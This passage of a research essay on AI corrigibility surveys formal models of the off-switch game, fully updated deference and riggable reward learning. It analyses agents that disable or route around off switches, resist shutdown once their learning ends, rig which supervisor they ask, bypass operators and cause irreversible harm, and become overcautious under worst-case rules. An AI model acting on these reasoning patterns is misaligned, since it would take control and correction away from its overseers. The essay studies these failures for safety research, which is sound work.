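Neth argues that the theorem does not guarantee deference even from an agent that is uncertain about people's preferences. He first objects that such an agent may not value learning. Good's theorem is known to fail for agents with imprecise probabilities and agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, among others, and Neth thinks designers might want to build both kinds. Good's theorem also requires an agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes's rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an advanced agent would realise that it is a physical system whose reasoning can go wrong. Neth points out that any chance of such a failure, however small, makes it rational to refuse information in some situation.

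That rules out a guarantee, but it need not make much difference in a particular case. The farm agent is better off asking unless it expects to misread its evidence almost half the time. For the confident Rob, a much lower error rate would be enough to make asking the worse choice.

Neth's second objection is that the agent may misread the answer. The signal might be noisy, or Alice might lie about what she wants or deceive herself. The 1.2% threshold comes from his example, and he notes that it would be even lower if Rob were more confident.

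The example also shows the difference between deferring and learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had treated as nearly the same thing. Suppose 2% of Alice's answers are misleading. If she refuses, Rob concludes that there is only a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. But she would gain 45 on average if she liked it and lose 5 if she didn't, so booking is still worth about +2.8. So Rob would book the hotel regardless of her answer. Listening to her and then deciding for himself is worth 40, the same as not asking, while being bound by her answer is worth about 39.7. Good's theorem still holds, since listening does Rob no harm, but the theorem gives him no reason to obey her.

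Neth accepts that Rob is right to book if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable, since a refusal from Alice is quite likely to be a mistake. But he worries that nobody knows how to make sure those beliefs are reasonable. The off-switch game was attractive because designers who couldn't write down the right reward would still get a robot that deferred to them. If people sometimes send misleading signals, the designers have to get the robot's prior probabilities right instead, and that may be just as hard.

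He gives the example, adapted from Russell's book, of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot that is confident in the plan and distrusts people's answers might carry it out without asking. To do so, it must think that L, the expected loss from an orange sky, is small. If it assigned even a modest probability to people hating an orange sky, L would be very large and the robot would ask. So the example depends on a mistaken prior, which is Neth's point, and the mistake could not be undone.

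### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the person perfectly rational. In its File Deletion Game, a woman wants to delete some files, and an AI assistant has code that might do it. She knows which version of the operating system her computer has, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations of version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

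| Her operating system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0 she expects −1 from running it, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she expects +2, so she approves. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The assistant then bypasses her half the time, even though she is rational, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best they can do without talking to each other.

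She can't tell the useful legacy code from the modern code that would crash her computer. When the assistant asks only about modern code, she can infer from being asked that the code is modern. If the assistant could tell her which kind it was, it could ask every time, and the average would rise to 2.

Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer to a rational person whose observations include everything useful in its own. If the agent's observations include everything useful in the person's, it never needs to defer. They also show that giving the person more information does not always move the agent towards deferring. Their counterexample uses three versions of the operating system and two new types of code.

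| Her operating system | Running code A | Running code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by asking about both types of code. She approves only on version 2.0, and the average is 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant does best by running code A without asking and asking only about code B. She then refuses on version 1.0 and approves on the other two, and the average rises to about 1.33. Her extra information makes her a better judge of code B, but she can use it fully only if she can infer from being asked that the code is B.

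Giving the assistant less information, or letting it send a slightly wider range of messages, can also make it defer less. When both players use the best joint plan, more information never lowers their expected payoff. But if the person ignores what the assistant's question reveals, giving her more information can leave her worse off, so the assistant might prefer to keep her uninformed.

A failure to defer isn't obviously bad when it gives the person more of what she wants. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoffs may not capture all her preferences. In both examples, the assistant acts alone only with code that can lose at most 2, and asks about the code that can lose 5. This is reassuring, but no theorem establishes it in general. Garber and colleagues also say they don't know how often such cases arise in practice.

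Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a case in which an agent fails to ask about a serious danger. A warehouse robot plans to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, so the expected result is −840, compared with +430 if the bracket were sound. The operator can't see the bracket and puts the chance of the hazard at 30%, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. Asking a question lowers the result by 100.

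If the operator doesn't treat the question as evidence, she still expects +49 and approves. The robot foresees this, so it saves the 100 by not asking and pulls the stack down. She would refuse only if she had thought the hazard more than about 34% likely before the question. If they both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she refuses immediately. Asking is then worthwhile if the robot thinks there is at least a 12% chance that she minds toppled stacks.

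Tong's result depends partly on the robot being able only to go ahead or ask. The robot in the original game could also switch itself off, and with that option it would usually do so here. It assigns a 50% probability to the operator losing 840, so it would go ahead only if an operator who didn't mind would gain more than 840. But the example shows that a person who routinely approves requests can remove an agent's reason to make them. Tong shows that the operator can come to suspect a hazard by watching what happens over many rounds, but this is little use if the first accident does the irreversible damage.

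### Learned preferences and options nobody can rank

In the original game, the robot starts with a belief about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models where this belief comes from. The person sends the robot a record of her choices between pairs of options. The robot uses the record to estimate how much she values each option and how uncertain each estimate is. It then adopts a new option, keeps her current one, or proposes the new one and lets her decide. She is "boundedly rational" if random noise affects her choices, so that she sometimes picks the worse of two similar options.

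| | Robot certain of her values | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational person | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
| Boundedly rational person | Deferring is never best | Depends on the robot's doubt and her errors |

If a robot is penalised for sending messages and is certain of a person's values, it never defers to her, even if she is rational. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that someone who wants to keep her off switch should not penalise the robot for asking questions.

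Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which robots learned from 30 noisy choices. Robots that kept only their best estimate of the person's values never deferred. Robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes did, and three ways of approximating that uncertainty gave similar results. The proof already guarantees the first result, so the simulations illustrate the theorem more than they test it. The paper also counts every failure to defer as disabling the off switch. This seems too strong, because a robot that keeps the person's current option without asking has done nothing she would need to stop.

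Their model partly resolves Neth's worry about lying. A person has no reason to mislead a robot that is trying to maximise her payoff, at least if she chooses without random noise. But this doesn't help if she is mistaken about what she wants.

She may also be unable to rank the options. Suppose the farm's designers care about both income and flowers but have no exchange rate between them. Clearing the meadow is better by one standard and worse by the other. Benavoli and colleagues extend the game to such cases by giving the person several utility functions and comparing the robot's options on all of them. With a rational person and an uncertain robot, they can prove only that deferring is never dominated, meaning that no alternative is better by every standard. This is much weaker than showing that the robot should defer, because acting without asking may also be undominated.

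Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add that a person who is forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational. She may approve clearing on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday. A robot that assumes she has a single ranking will treat the change as an error and trust her answers less. If it is also fairly confident in its own judgment, it may stop asking her. Benavoli et al. therefore want people to be able to answer that two options are incomparable, which current methods for training language models on human choices usually don't allow.

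### What remains of the theorem

The theorem is correct, and the result about redundant observations extends it to people who don't know everything themselves, as long as they know what the agent knows. Once people make mistakes and questions have a cost c, the guarantee becomes a condition. An agent that would otherwise act should defer when

(1 − n) × L > m × G + c

The left side is the loss that correct refusals prevent, and the right side is the gain that wrong refusals prevent plus any loss from asking. The agent estimates all of these quantities itself, so the result depends on how likely it thinks it is to be wrong. The table shows this for the farm agent, assuming equal error rates and no loss from asking.

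| Probability that the designers want flowers | G | L | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 6 | 46% |
| 10% | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 1% | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | Deferring never pays |

Doubt about its reward can therefore give an agent a strong reason to let people stop it, particularly before an action that could do great and permanent harm. But the agent must already take seriously the kind of mistake its designers made. If they forgot the flowers both when they wrote the reward and when they listed the ways it might be wrong, the agent has no reason to ask, as in the last row.

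Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limit, which is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could find out what she wants some other way, it might do better to disable the switch, learn this and then decide for itself.

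## When learning ends, fails or can be steered

The farm agent's reason to wait, like the robot's reason to defer, depends on getting new evidence. That evidence can run out or be uninformative from the start, and sometimes the agent can choose which conclusion it will support.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, think that reward uncertainty can't keep a machine under control, because the machine can disable its off switch and then learn what people want. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI system that assigns a probability of one third to each of three utility functions and believes that people know which one is correct. When it starts to pursue the first, its programmers walk towards the shutdown button, so it concludes that the first is wrong and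 assigns a probability of one half to each of the other two.

Suppose two candidate reward functions remain, and the system could achieve 100 if it knew which was correct. Any action that scores well on one scores badly on the other, so acting now is worth only 50 on average. People would achieve 60 without the system. If the system must choose between acting now and shutting down, it should shut down, even though it is more capable than they are.

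But it can also prevent the shutdown, study people until it knows which function is correct, and then pursue that one. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth more than 60 if the learning takes four periods or fewer.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates how badly things could go once a system has finished learning. In its example, a system's goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and it has a reason to let people switch it off only while it doesn't know the colour. Once it asks and learns that the colour is red, it no longer has that reason, and it makes red paperclips.

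Designers might try to convince the system that it can't learn the correct function by watching people. Arbital's objection is that the system defers only because it expects people's actions to suit the correct function, and if they do, watching them will reveal it. As *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* also notes, uncertainty about utility matters only while there is still something to learn, so a system with doubts that no observation can resolve acts on the mean reward. Suppose the farm's designers will say nothing more, and the agent still gives the flower hypothesis a probability of 10%. Clearing the meadow is worth 7 on average, so the agent clears it and accepts a 10% chance of a permanent mistake.

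Arbital adds that a system able to foresee this outcome would behave from the start as if it had already finished learning. This claim seems too strong for irreversible actions. An agent can foresee that it will stop deferring but not yet know which reward it will then pursue. Until it knows, it has as much reason as before to leave the meadow intact. Because it expects to learn more, the agent may disable its off switch, but it will also avoid clearing the meadow for now.

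### Whether the agent is right to refuse

Defenders of reward uncertainty reply that fully updated deference is not a separate problem. They add what people really want to the list of candidate rewards, since the paperclip example leaves it out. They then point out that the system refuses to shut down because it expects to achieve more, judged by people's own values, than people would without it.

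If that expectation is correct, pressing the button gets people 60 instead of 100, and they are better off if the system continues. If it is wrong, the error must come from a bad prior, a mistake in updating or a bug, any of which would endanger almost any design. On this view, the real difficulties are choosing a good prior and devoting resources to accurate beliefs when competitors may not.

I think this reply is right about the cause, but accepting it means giving up the main appeal of deference, which was that designers could still stop the machine even if they had made mistakes.

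An agent can become certain of what its designers want and still be wrong. Suppose the designers of a farm agent really care about the skylarks that nest in the meadow, but the agent's candidate reward functions mention only crops and flowers. When the designers stop it from clearing the meadow, the agent becomes sure that they want flowers. It then plans to resow the meadow with showier flowers, which would drive the skylarks away for good. The designers object, but none of the agent's candidates makes resowing harmful, so it treats the objection as a mistake. Nothing the designers say can make it consider the skylarks, because under Bayes's rule a candidate that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero.

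*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell on this point. Russell argues that finding a rule by which a machine can learn human values is much easier than writing the values down, just as it is easier to write a square-root algorithm than to guess the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that the rule is probably simpler, but objects that if it leads the machine to the wrong values, the machine will pursue them and resist shutdown, even though the rule was about people. Russell maintains that the machine would still let people switch it off.

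### A mistake the agent cannot doubt

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines what happens when the designers make a mistake that the machine's uncertainty doesn't cover. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine tries to maximise a person's reward while learning from her behaviour what that reward is. In Carey's game, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the person knows which, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50.

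In 10% of cases, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the machine calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. This is either 2 or 54, both better than 1, so the machine takes the risky action whatever the person advises. The case where the sign is wrong and θ is 1 has a 5% chance and contributes −2.5 to the average result. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative however well the person plays.

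An off switch doesn't help if the machine can choose whether to obey it. The faulty machine is still uncertain about θ, but it prefers to continue whichever value θ has. If the programmers force it to obey the switch, the person can get an average of 0.9. But if the machine can take a route that avoids the switch, it will, because the person might otherwise switch it off.

Carey also considers rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, the machine shuts down even when it is working properly, and the result is 0. If the reward equals what it would have received by continuing, its choice depends on trivial side effects. It accepts shutdown if avoiding it has a slight disadvantage, and avoids shutdown if, for example, it can use the switch's parts for something else.

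The sign error is in the reward function, but Carey says a wrong prior would cause the same problem after a trivial change to the games. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply in either case, because it assumes the machine's beliefs about the person's reward are correct. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, simple module that programmers can verify, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it.

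*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers five conditions for corrigibility, an agent's acceptance of correction and shutdown. It proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five across a class of environments in which the agent can, among other things, switch itself off or rewire its own reward. It therefore proposes several reward functions in strict order of priority, so that the task counts only after the safety rewards have ruled out certain actions. Benavoli and colleagues also think that uncertainty is not enough, and that agents need "non-Archimedean" utilities, under which no amount of a lesser good makes up for losing a greater one. Such an agent might spare the meadow because of its priorities, even if it expected to learn nothing.

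### Evidence through a faulty channel

Everitt and colleagues' theorem about suspect scores allows for every possible corruption of the reward, but they also show that some natural restrictions don't solve the problem. They assume that the agent can move freely between states, that high rewards are common and that only two states actually have corrupt rewards. Even then, an agent that tries to maximise its true reward can miss out on almost all of it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and any of 100 states could be corrupt, its average loss per step can approach 0.99.

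Once this agent has visited every state, it settles on the one it thinks best. But another possible world would have produced exactly the same observations while giving that state the lowest true reward. The result concerns the worst world in the class, so an agent whose prior makes that world unlikely can still expect to do well. However, it can't check that prior, and it gains nothing by waiting for more of the same signal.

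This problem arises because an ordinary learning agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other evidence to correct a reading that is too high. Everitt and colleagues propose letting the agent learn about states it is not in, for example by watching an expert, reading stories or asking a supervisor to evaluate a situation. Their smallest example has two states, at most one of which gives false readings. If the agent can read each state's reward only in that state, and the readings are 0 and 1, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0 or both 1. If it can read both rewards in each state, and the readings from the two states agree, it knows that they are true.

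In general, if at most q states give false reports, the agent can learn a state's true reward from a state it knows to be reliable, or by majority vote if more than 2q states report on it. The farm agent could likewise compare the fence with a letter and a neighbour's account, if at most one of them is wrong. This fails if the same misunderstanding affects all three. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so nothing it does is irreversible and it can explore at random until it knows its true reward. A farm agent that explored at random would soon clear the meadow.

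### Behaviour without a theory of mistakes

Independent evidence about the designers still needs interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Any reward function can produce any behaviour if paired with a suitable planner, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function.

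Armstrong and Mindermann's proof requires only a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the person wants. The designers' fence, for instance, could have been put up by people who want flowers and act sensibly, by people who want crops and reliably do the opposite of what would help, or by people who want nothing and put up fences regardless. Observing the person for longer wouldn't show which explanation is right, because they assume the observer can already predict everything the person will do.

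Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't help us work out what people want, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only a few instructions, so the claim that people want the opposite of what they seem to want is about as simple as the sensible one. Explanations that leave out real preferences are simpler still. The argument is partly informal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language that favours the sensible explanation.

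The farm agent's calculations relied on such an assumption. The agent assumed that designers who want flowers fence a meadow 80% of the time and designers who want crops do so 10% of the time. Suppose instead that it thinks there is an even chance that its designers act against their own wishes, which would swap those two figures. A fence then has a probability of 45% under either hypothesis. Seeing one leaves the probability of the flower hypothesis at 0.3, so looking over the hedge is worth nothing.

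Hardly anyone has such doubts about other people. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people judge each other's irrationality and often agree, which suggests that they share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. They conclude that designers have to build in some of these assumptions, because a machine can't learn them from behaviour alone. This limits what an agent can learn by observation, but an agent with sensible assumptions can still learn a great deal.

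### Rewards that no experiment reveals

In some problems, no assumption about people's mistakes would help. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* studies agents that don't perceive their reward directly. In its first example, the best action depends on which of two hypotheses is true, but both predict the same observations whatever the agent does. The agent can never find out which is true, even though it knows how the world works and can undo everything it does. A farm agent in this position should clear the meadow at once, because waiting would teach it nothing.

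The essay distinguishes rewards that an agent happens not to observe from rewards that nobody could observe. A woman in Dominica who gives money to prevent malaria in Africa may never see the people she helps, but somebody could check on them. If she instead valued the happiness of a being whose existence made no observable difference to anything, no experiment could measure it. The essay therefore restricts rewards to features of the world that have observable consequences, and proves that for each such reward some experiment gives an estimate that is right on average.

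The experiment may itself do damage. In another example, a machine makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to check on the work, but opening it sets off the machinery and ruins whatever is inside. A landowner would have a similar problem if she could find out whether a rare orchid grew in her meadow only by digging the meadow up, because, like the agent on the ice, she would learn the answer too late to use it.

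The essay also derives a limit on how much reward an agent loses while it learns, but assumes there are no traps, meaning states with permanent bad consequences. To deal with traps, it suggests an outside adviser who knows where they are. This again makes the agent's safety depend on somebody who already knows which losses matter.

### Choosing the lesson

An agent that can learn may still try to avoid learning. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes an agent that assigns equal probability to cakes and deaths being the right thing to value. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, and already knows that the answer will be "cake", it expects to value only cakes and bake one, which is worth 1. Since 1 is less than 1.5, it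 chooses not to ask.

The agent has gone wrong by treating the answer as something that makes cake right and not as news that cake was right all along. Armstrong's first repair is a rule that he calls conservation of expected ethics:

expected probability of each candidate after any action = its probability now

If an agent knows it would hear "cake", it must already favour cake. But this rule isn't enough. Suppose the agent knows that it could make three of one thing or only one of the other, and will soon find out which is which. If it stays undecided between cake and death, it can make three of the easier one, for an expected reward of 1.5. If someone tells it that the harder one is right, it expects only 1. It therefore avoids being told, even though cake and death each have a probability of one half either way. The rule has to hold given every further fact, including which option is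 harder.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turn this into a general distinction. A learning process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world settle the true reward and the agent's actions can only reveal them:

P(reward | history) = Σ P(reward | world) × P(world | history)

The sum is over the worlds the agent might be in. A weaker condition is that the process is unriggable, which means that the agent's plans can't change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over what it might see.

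Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the first answer as a goal. Becoming a banker is worth 10 to a child with that goal, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 to a child with the other. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one just reveals a fact. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a goal by choosing whom to ask. The child asks the mother even if this carries a penalty of 1 under both goals, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1.

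The farm agent would behave the same way if it accepted the answer of whichever designer it asked first. Suppose it knows that the accountant will say crops and the gardener will say flowers. It will clear the meadow for +10 if it asks the accountant first, or leave it for 0 if it asks the gardener first, so it would give up anything less than 10 to reach the accountant first. It learns nothing from the conversation, since it knew both answers beforehand, but it then destroys the meadow as if it had learned that this was right.

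Unriggable processes can also go wrong. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether a chess-playing agent plays white or black, and its goal is to make its own side win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse this goal so that it tries to make its own side lose. The probability that its goal will be a win for white is one half whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the goal, because losing at chess is easier than winning.

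### A reward the agent cannot touch

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the true reward by what would have happened if the agent had followed some fixed plan. They compare three instructions. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody put in an envelope an hour ago can't change it. An agent told to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour can write that reward itself. An agent told to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on can still put a note in it, but that note is not evidence about its true reward.

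The experiment used a gridworld with the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. The agent lost 0.1 reward each turn. The ordinary agent gave both careers equal weight until it reached one of the parents, then accepted that parent's answer. The counterfactual agent's true reward was the one the mother would have named if the agent had gone straight to her. The table scores both agents by that reward.

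| What the agent knows about the answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is an independent coin toss | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 2.45 | 5.0 |
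| They will agree, with either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row the ordinary agent makes a pointless trip to get an answer it already has, and in the second it avoids getting an unfavorable one. The counterfactual agent does better in the first three rows partly because the mother's answer defines success, so the scores don't prove that she is the right person to ask.

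The remedy also requires somebody to specify in advance what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for the case for waiting, because the farm agent waits so that its designers can correct it later. The designers can stay free to change the learning process as they go, or fix it beforehand so that it is hard to rig, but doing both is difficult.

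### Acts that change the values themselves

People may not have a fixed reward to discover. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if a person can't know what it is like until she has it and it also changes what she cares about. Paul's best-known example is having a first child. Such a choice is often irreversible, and the person may later judge it by different values from those she held when she made it.

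Suppose the landowner currently values crops at −1 a period. She knows that after one period of farming she would come to value them at +2, and that she could never bring the meadow back. By her present values, clearing it is worth −10. By the values she would have at each time, it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17. She has to decide which values to use, and waiting for evidence doesn't settle that, because she already knows how hers would change.

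The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that such decisions should rest on a weighted average of a person's past, present and future values. If the landowner gives her later values a weight of w and her present values the rest, clearing is worth

−1 − 9(1 − w) + 18w = −10 + 27w

She should clear the meadow if w is above about 0.37. This makes the disagreement precise, but she can't learn what w should be by observing the meadow or herself. She also has to put her present and future values on a common scale. And if leaving the meadow uncleared would make her love it more, she would end up glad of whichever choice she made.

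The farm agent is supposed to serve its designers' values, but its actions may also change those values. Suppose that 80% of designers who wanted flowers would get used to a bare field at once and come to like the crops. The probability that the designers approve after clearing would then be 0.7 + 0.24 = 0.94. Clearing is worth only 1 by the values they hold now, but if the agent scores it by what they will think afterwards, it is worth 9.4 − 1.2 = 8.2, which is more than the 6.3 the agent expects from waiting.

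It seems better to judge the action by what the designers would have wanted if the agent had not taken it. That stops the agent from benefiting if they merely resign themselves to the result, but it also ignores anything they might learn from seeing the crops grow. To distinguish resignation from learning, the agent has to ask which changes of mind the designers would now accept as improvements. London and Mohseni's theorem about reflection depends on the same kind of trust in one's later values.

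Armstrong proposes instead an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. It maximises one utility function until its designers replace that function, then maximises the new one. It gains nothing by causing or preventing the change, so it has no motive to manipulate its designers. But it also has no reason to preserve what its later values will require. If its present function favours crops, it will clear the meadow even if it knows that its designers will tell it to care about flowers the next day.

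## Caution from worst-case reasoning

The arguments for waiting so far assume that the agent will receive evidence about its reward and know how to use it. If it won't, an agent that maximises its average reward has no reason to avoid an action that looks good on average. But an agent that judges each action by the worst reward it might plausibly bring can still avoid irreversible actions.

Suppose the farm agent gives the flower hypothesis a probability of only 1% and expects to learn nothing more. Clearing the meadow is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7 on average, but −20 in the worst case. Leaving it alone is worth 0 under both hypotheses. An agent that follows the worst-case rule therefore leaves the meadow alone, giving up an expected 9.7 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 20. It would do the same if the probability were one in a billion.

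The best reason to adopt a worst-case rule is that the agent's probabilities may be worthless. Nobody has good grounds for putting the chance of a forgotten value at 1% rather than 10%, and the rule gives the same answer for both. But like other kinds of risk aversion, it also blocks reversible actions. If the meadow grew back on its own after one bad period, clearing it would still have a worst case of −2.

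### Averaging over the worst few per cent

A gentler rule scores an action by its average over the worst fraction α of the agent's probability. Risk analysts call this the conditional value at risk. If the flower hypothesis has a probability p smaller than α, the worst fraction includes all of that hypothesis and part of the crop hypothesis, so clearing scores

[p × (−20) + (α − p) × 10] / α = 10 − 30p/α

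The agent refuses to clear when p is above α/3.

| What the agent averages over | Refuses to clear if the flower hypothesis is more likely than |
|---|---|
| The worst case only | 0 |
| The worst 1% | 0.33% |
| The worst 5% | 1.7% |
| The worst 20% | 6.7% |
| Everything | 33% |

A plain quantile rule uses a single point in the distribution instead. With a 5% quantile, the agent refuses to clear if the flower hypothesis is more than 5% likely and clears if it is less likely, whether the possible loss is 20 or 20 million. The average is better for irreversible actions because it accounts for the size of the loss. Somebody still has to choose α, and that choice can determine whether the agent clears.

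*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) uses a sampled version of the averaging rule. The agent draws N candidate rewards from its beliefs, scores its policy by the average of the k worst, and adjusts the policy to raise that score. If the farm agent used the single worst of 20 draws, it would refuse to clear when the flower hypothesis was more than about 2% likely.

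The candidate rewards came from 2,000 neural networks trained separately on the same examples. The agent received a reward of +1 for naming a handwritten digit correctly and 0 for a mistake. An eleventh action, representing a request for help, always gave a reward of 0.25. The researchers then showed the agent pictures of clothing and letters, with no further feedback, and recorded how often it asked for help.

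| Pictures | Ordinary agent | Worst of 20, one policy for all pictures | Worst of 20, a separate policy for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | About 2% | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | About 1% | 6% | 68% |

The networks predicted similar rewards for the eleventh action, asking for help, because its reward had always been the same. Their predictions for the other actions differed when the picture was of a boot, so asking for help had the best worst case. The effect was weaker when one policy had to serve all the pictures, because a candidate that is very bad for one picture is seldom very bad for all of them. On ordinary digits, even the most cautious agents asked for help less than 2% of the time and named about 97% or more correctly.

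The agent had to learn from experience which action was safe. When the networks were trained on only 1% of the digits, with some noise in the rewards, the worst-case rule no longer made the agent ask for help, because the networks had too little data to predict confidently that asking gave a steady reward. An agent that is equally uncertain about every action has no safe option.

The same method worked in a small driving game. Obstacles appeared only beside the road during training, but on the road in the test. The cautious agents slowed down and hit fewer obstacles, while the ordinary agents almost always drove at full speed. The method assumes that the agent knows exactly what its actions will do and is unsure only about their rewards, which is rarely true of real driving.

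### Unfamiliar ground

Inverse reward design leaves a robot unsure of the reward for any terrain that its designer's tests left out. A robot that maximised its average reward would ignore this uncertainty, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sampled reward functions from the robot's beliefs and had it choose the route whose lowest reward across the samples was highest.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested a cautious robot on simulated maps that were 5% lava, using a reward written for maps of dirt and grass. In the harder tests, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 noisy measurements of each square. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. In another test, lava looked like the target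 to one sensor and like grass to the other. The literal robot headed for the lava, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

The robot avoids lava because lava is new to it, without having worked out that lava is dangerous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it would also avoid a giant pot of gold. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes a related method that favors actions whose possible rewards have low variance, so a possible windfall can count against an action as heavily as a possible disaster.

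The robot can look for the worst case over a whole route or at each step separately:

whole route: min over R of Σₜ R(sₜ)

step by step: Σₜ min over R of R(sₜ)

Suppose a route crosses one square of ice and one of lava. On one hypothesis ice is worth −5 and lava +1, and on the other the values are reversed. The route is worth −4 on both hypotheses, but the step-by-step method takes the lower value for each square and scores the route at −10, which neither hypothesis allows. This method still worked considerably better in the tests. The researchers suspect this was because they sampled only a limited number of rewards. The whole-route method needs a single sampled reward that gives every kind of terrain a low value, while the step-by-step method can take the low value for each kind from a different sample.

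### Why doing nothing looks safe

The worst-case rule favors leaving the meadow alone partly because we scored that option 0 on both hypotheses. Only the differences between options represent what the designers want, so we could equally well have scored clearing the meadow 0 on both instead.

| | Signal is right | Designers want flowers | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing, with leaving set to 0 | +10 | −20 | −20 |
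| Leaving, with leaving set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clearing, with clearing set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving, with clearing set to 0 | −10 | +20 | −10 |

Under each hypothesis, the gap between the options is the same in both versions, so an agent that averages would make the same choice in both. The worst-case agent leaves the meadow alone in the first version and clears it in the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this problem in general terms. If one option scores 0 under every candidate reward, a worst-case agent will choose it over any alternative that is not better under all of them.

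They tried several reference points. Setting the value of the starting position to zero makes the robot stay where it is when it is very unsure. Setting the value of the typical result of the training runs to zero makes the robot try to reproduce what it would have done in training. The second choice worked best. They attribute this to the test maps resembling the training maps, and they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

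We could avoid choosing a zero by comparing each option with the best one on the same hypothesis. Clearing the meadow falls short of the best option by at most 20, and leaving it alone by at most 10. An agent that minimises its greatest shortfall therefore leaves the meadow alone wherever we put the zero. This rule, called minimax regret, still doesn't use probabilities, so the agent would give up an expected 9.7 because of a 1% chance.

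Inaction can also have a bad worst case. Suppose the agent admits a one-in-a-million hypothesis under which its designers will go hungry without the crops and leaving the meadow is worth −30. Leaving now has a lower worst case than clearing, so the agent clears the meadow. If hunger counted as −20 instead, the two options would tie. An agent that considers enough hypotheses can find a disastrous one for every option, including inaction, and the worst-case rule then gives it no basis for choosing. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, cite experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

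The agent therefore has to leave some hypotheses out, and it can't use the worst-case rule to decide which. If it leaves out every hypothesis below a certain probability, it is again relying on the probabilities that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Plans that the agent will not carry out

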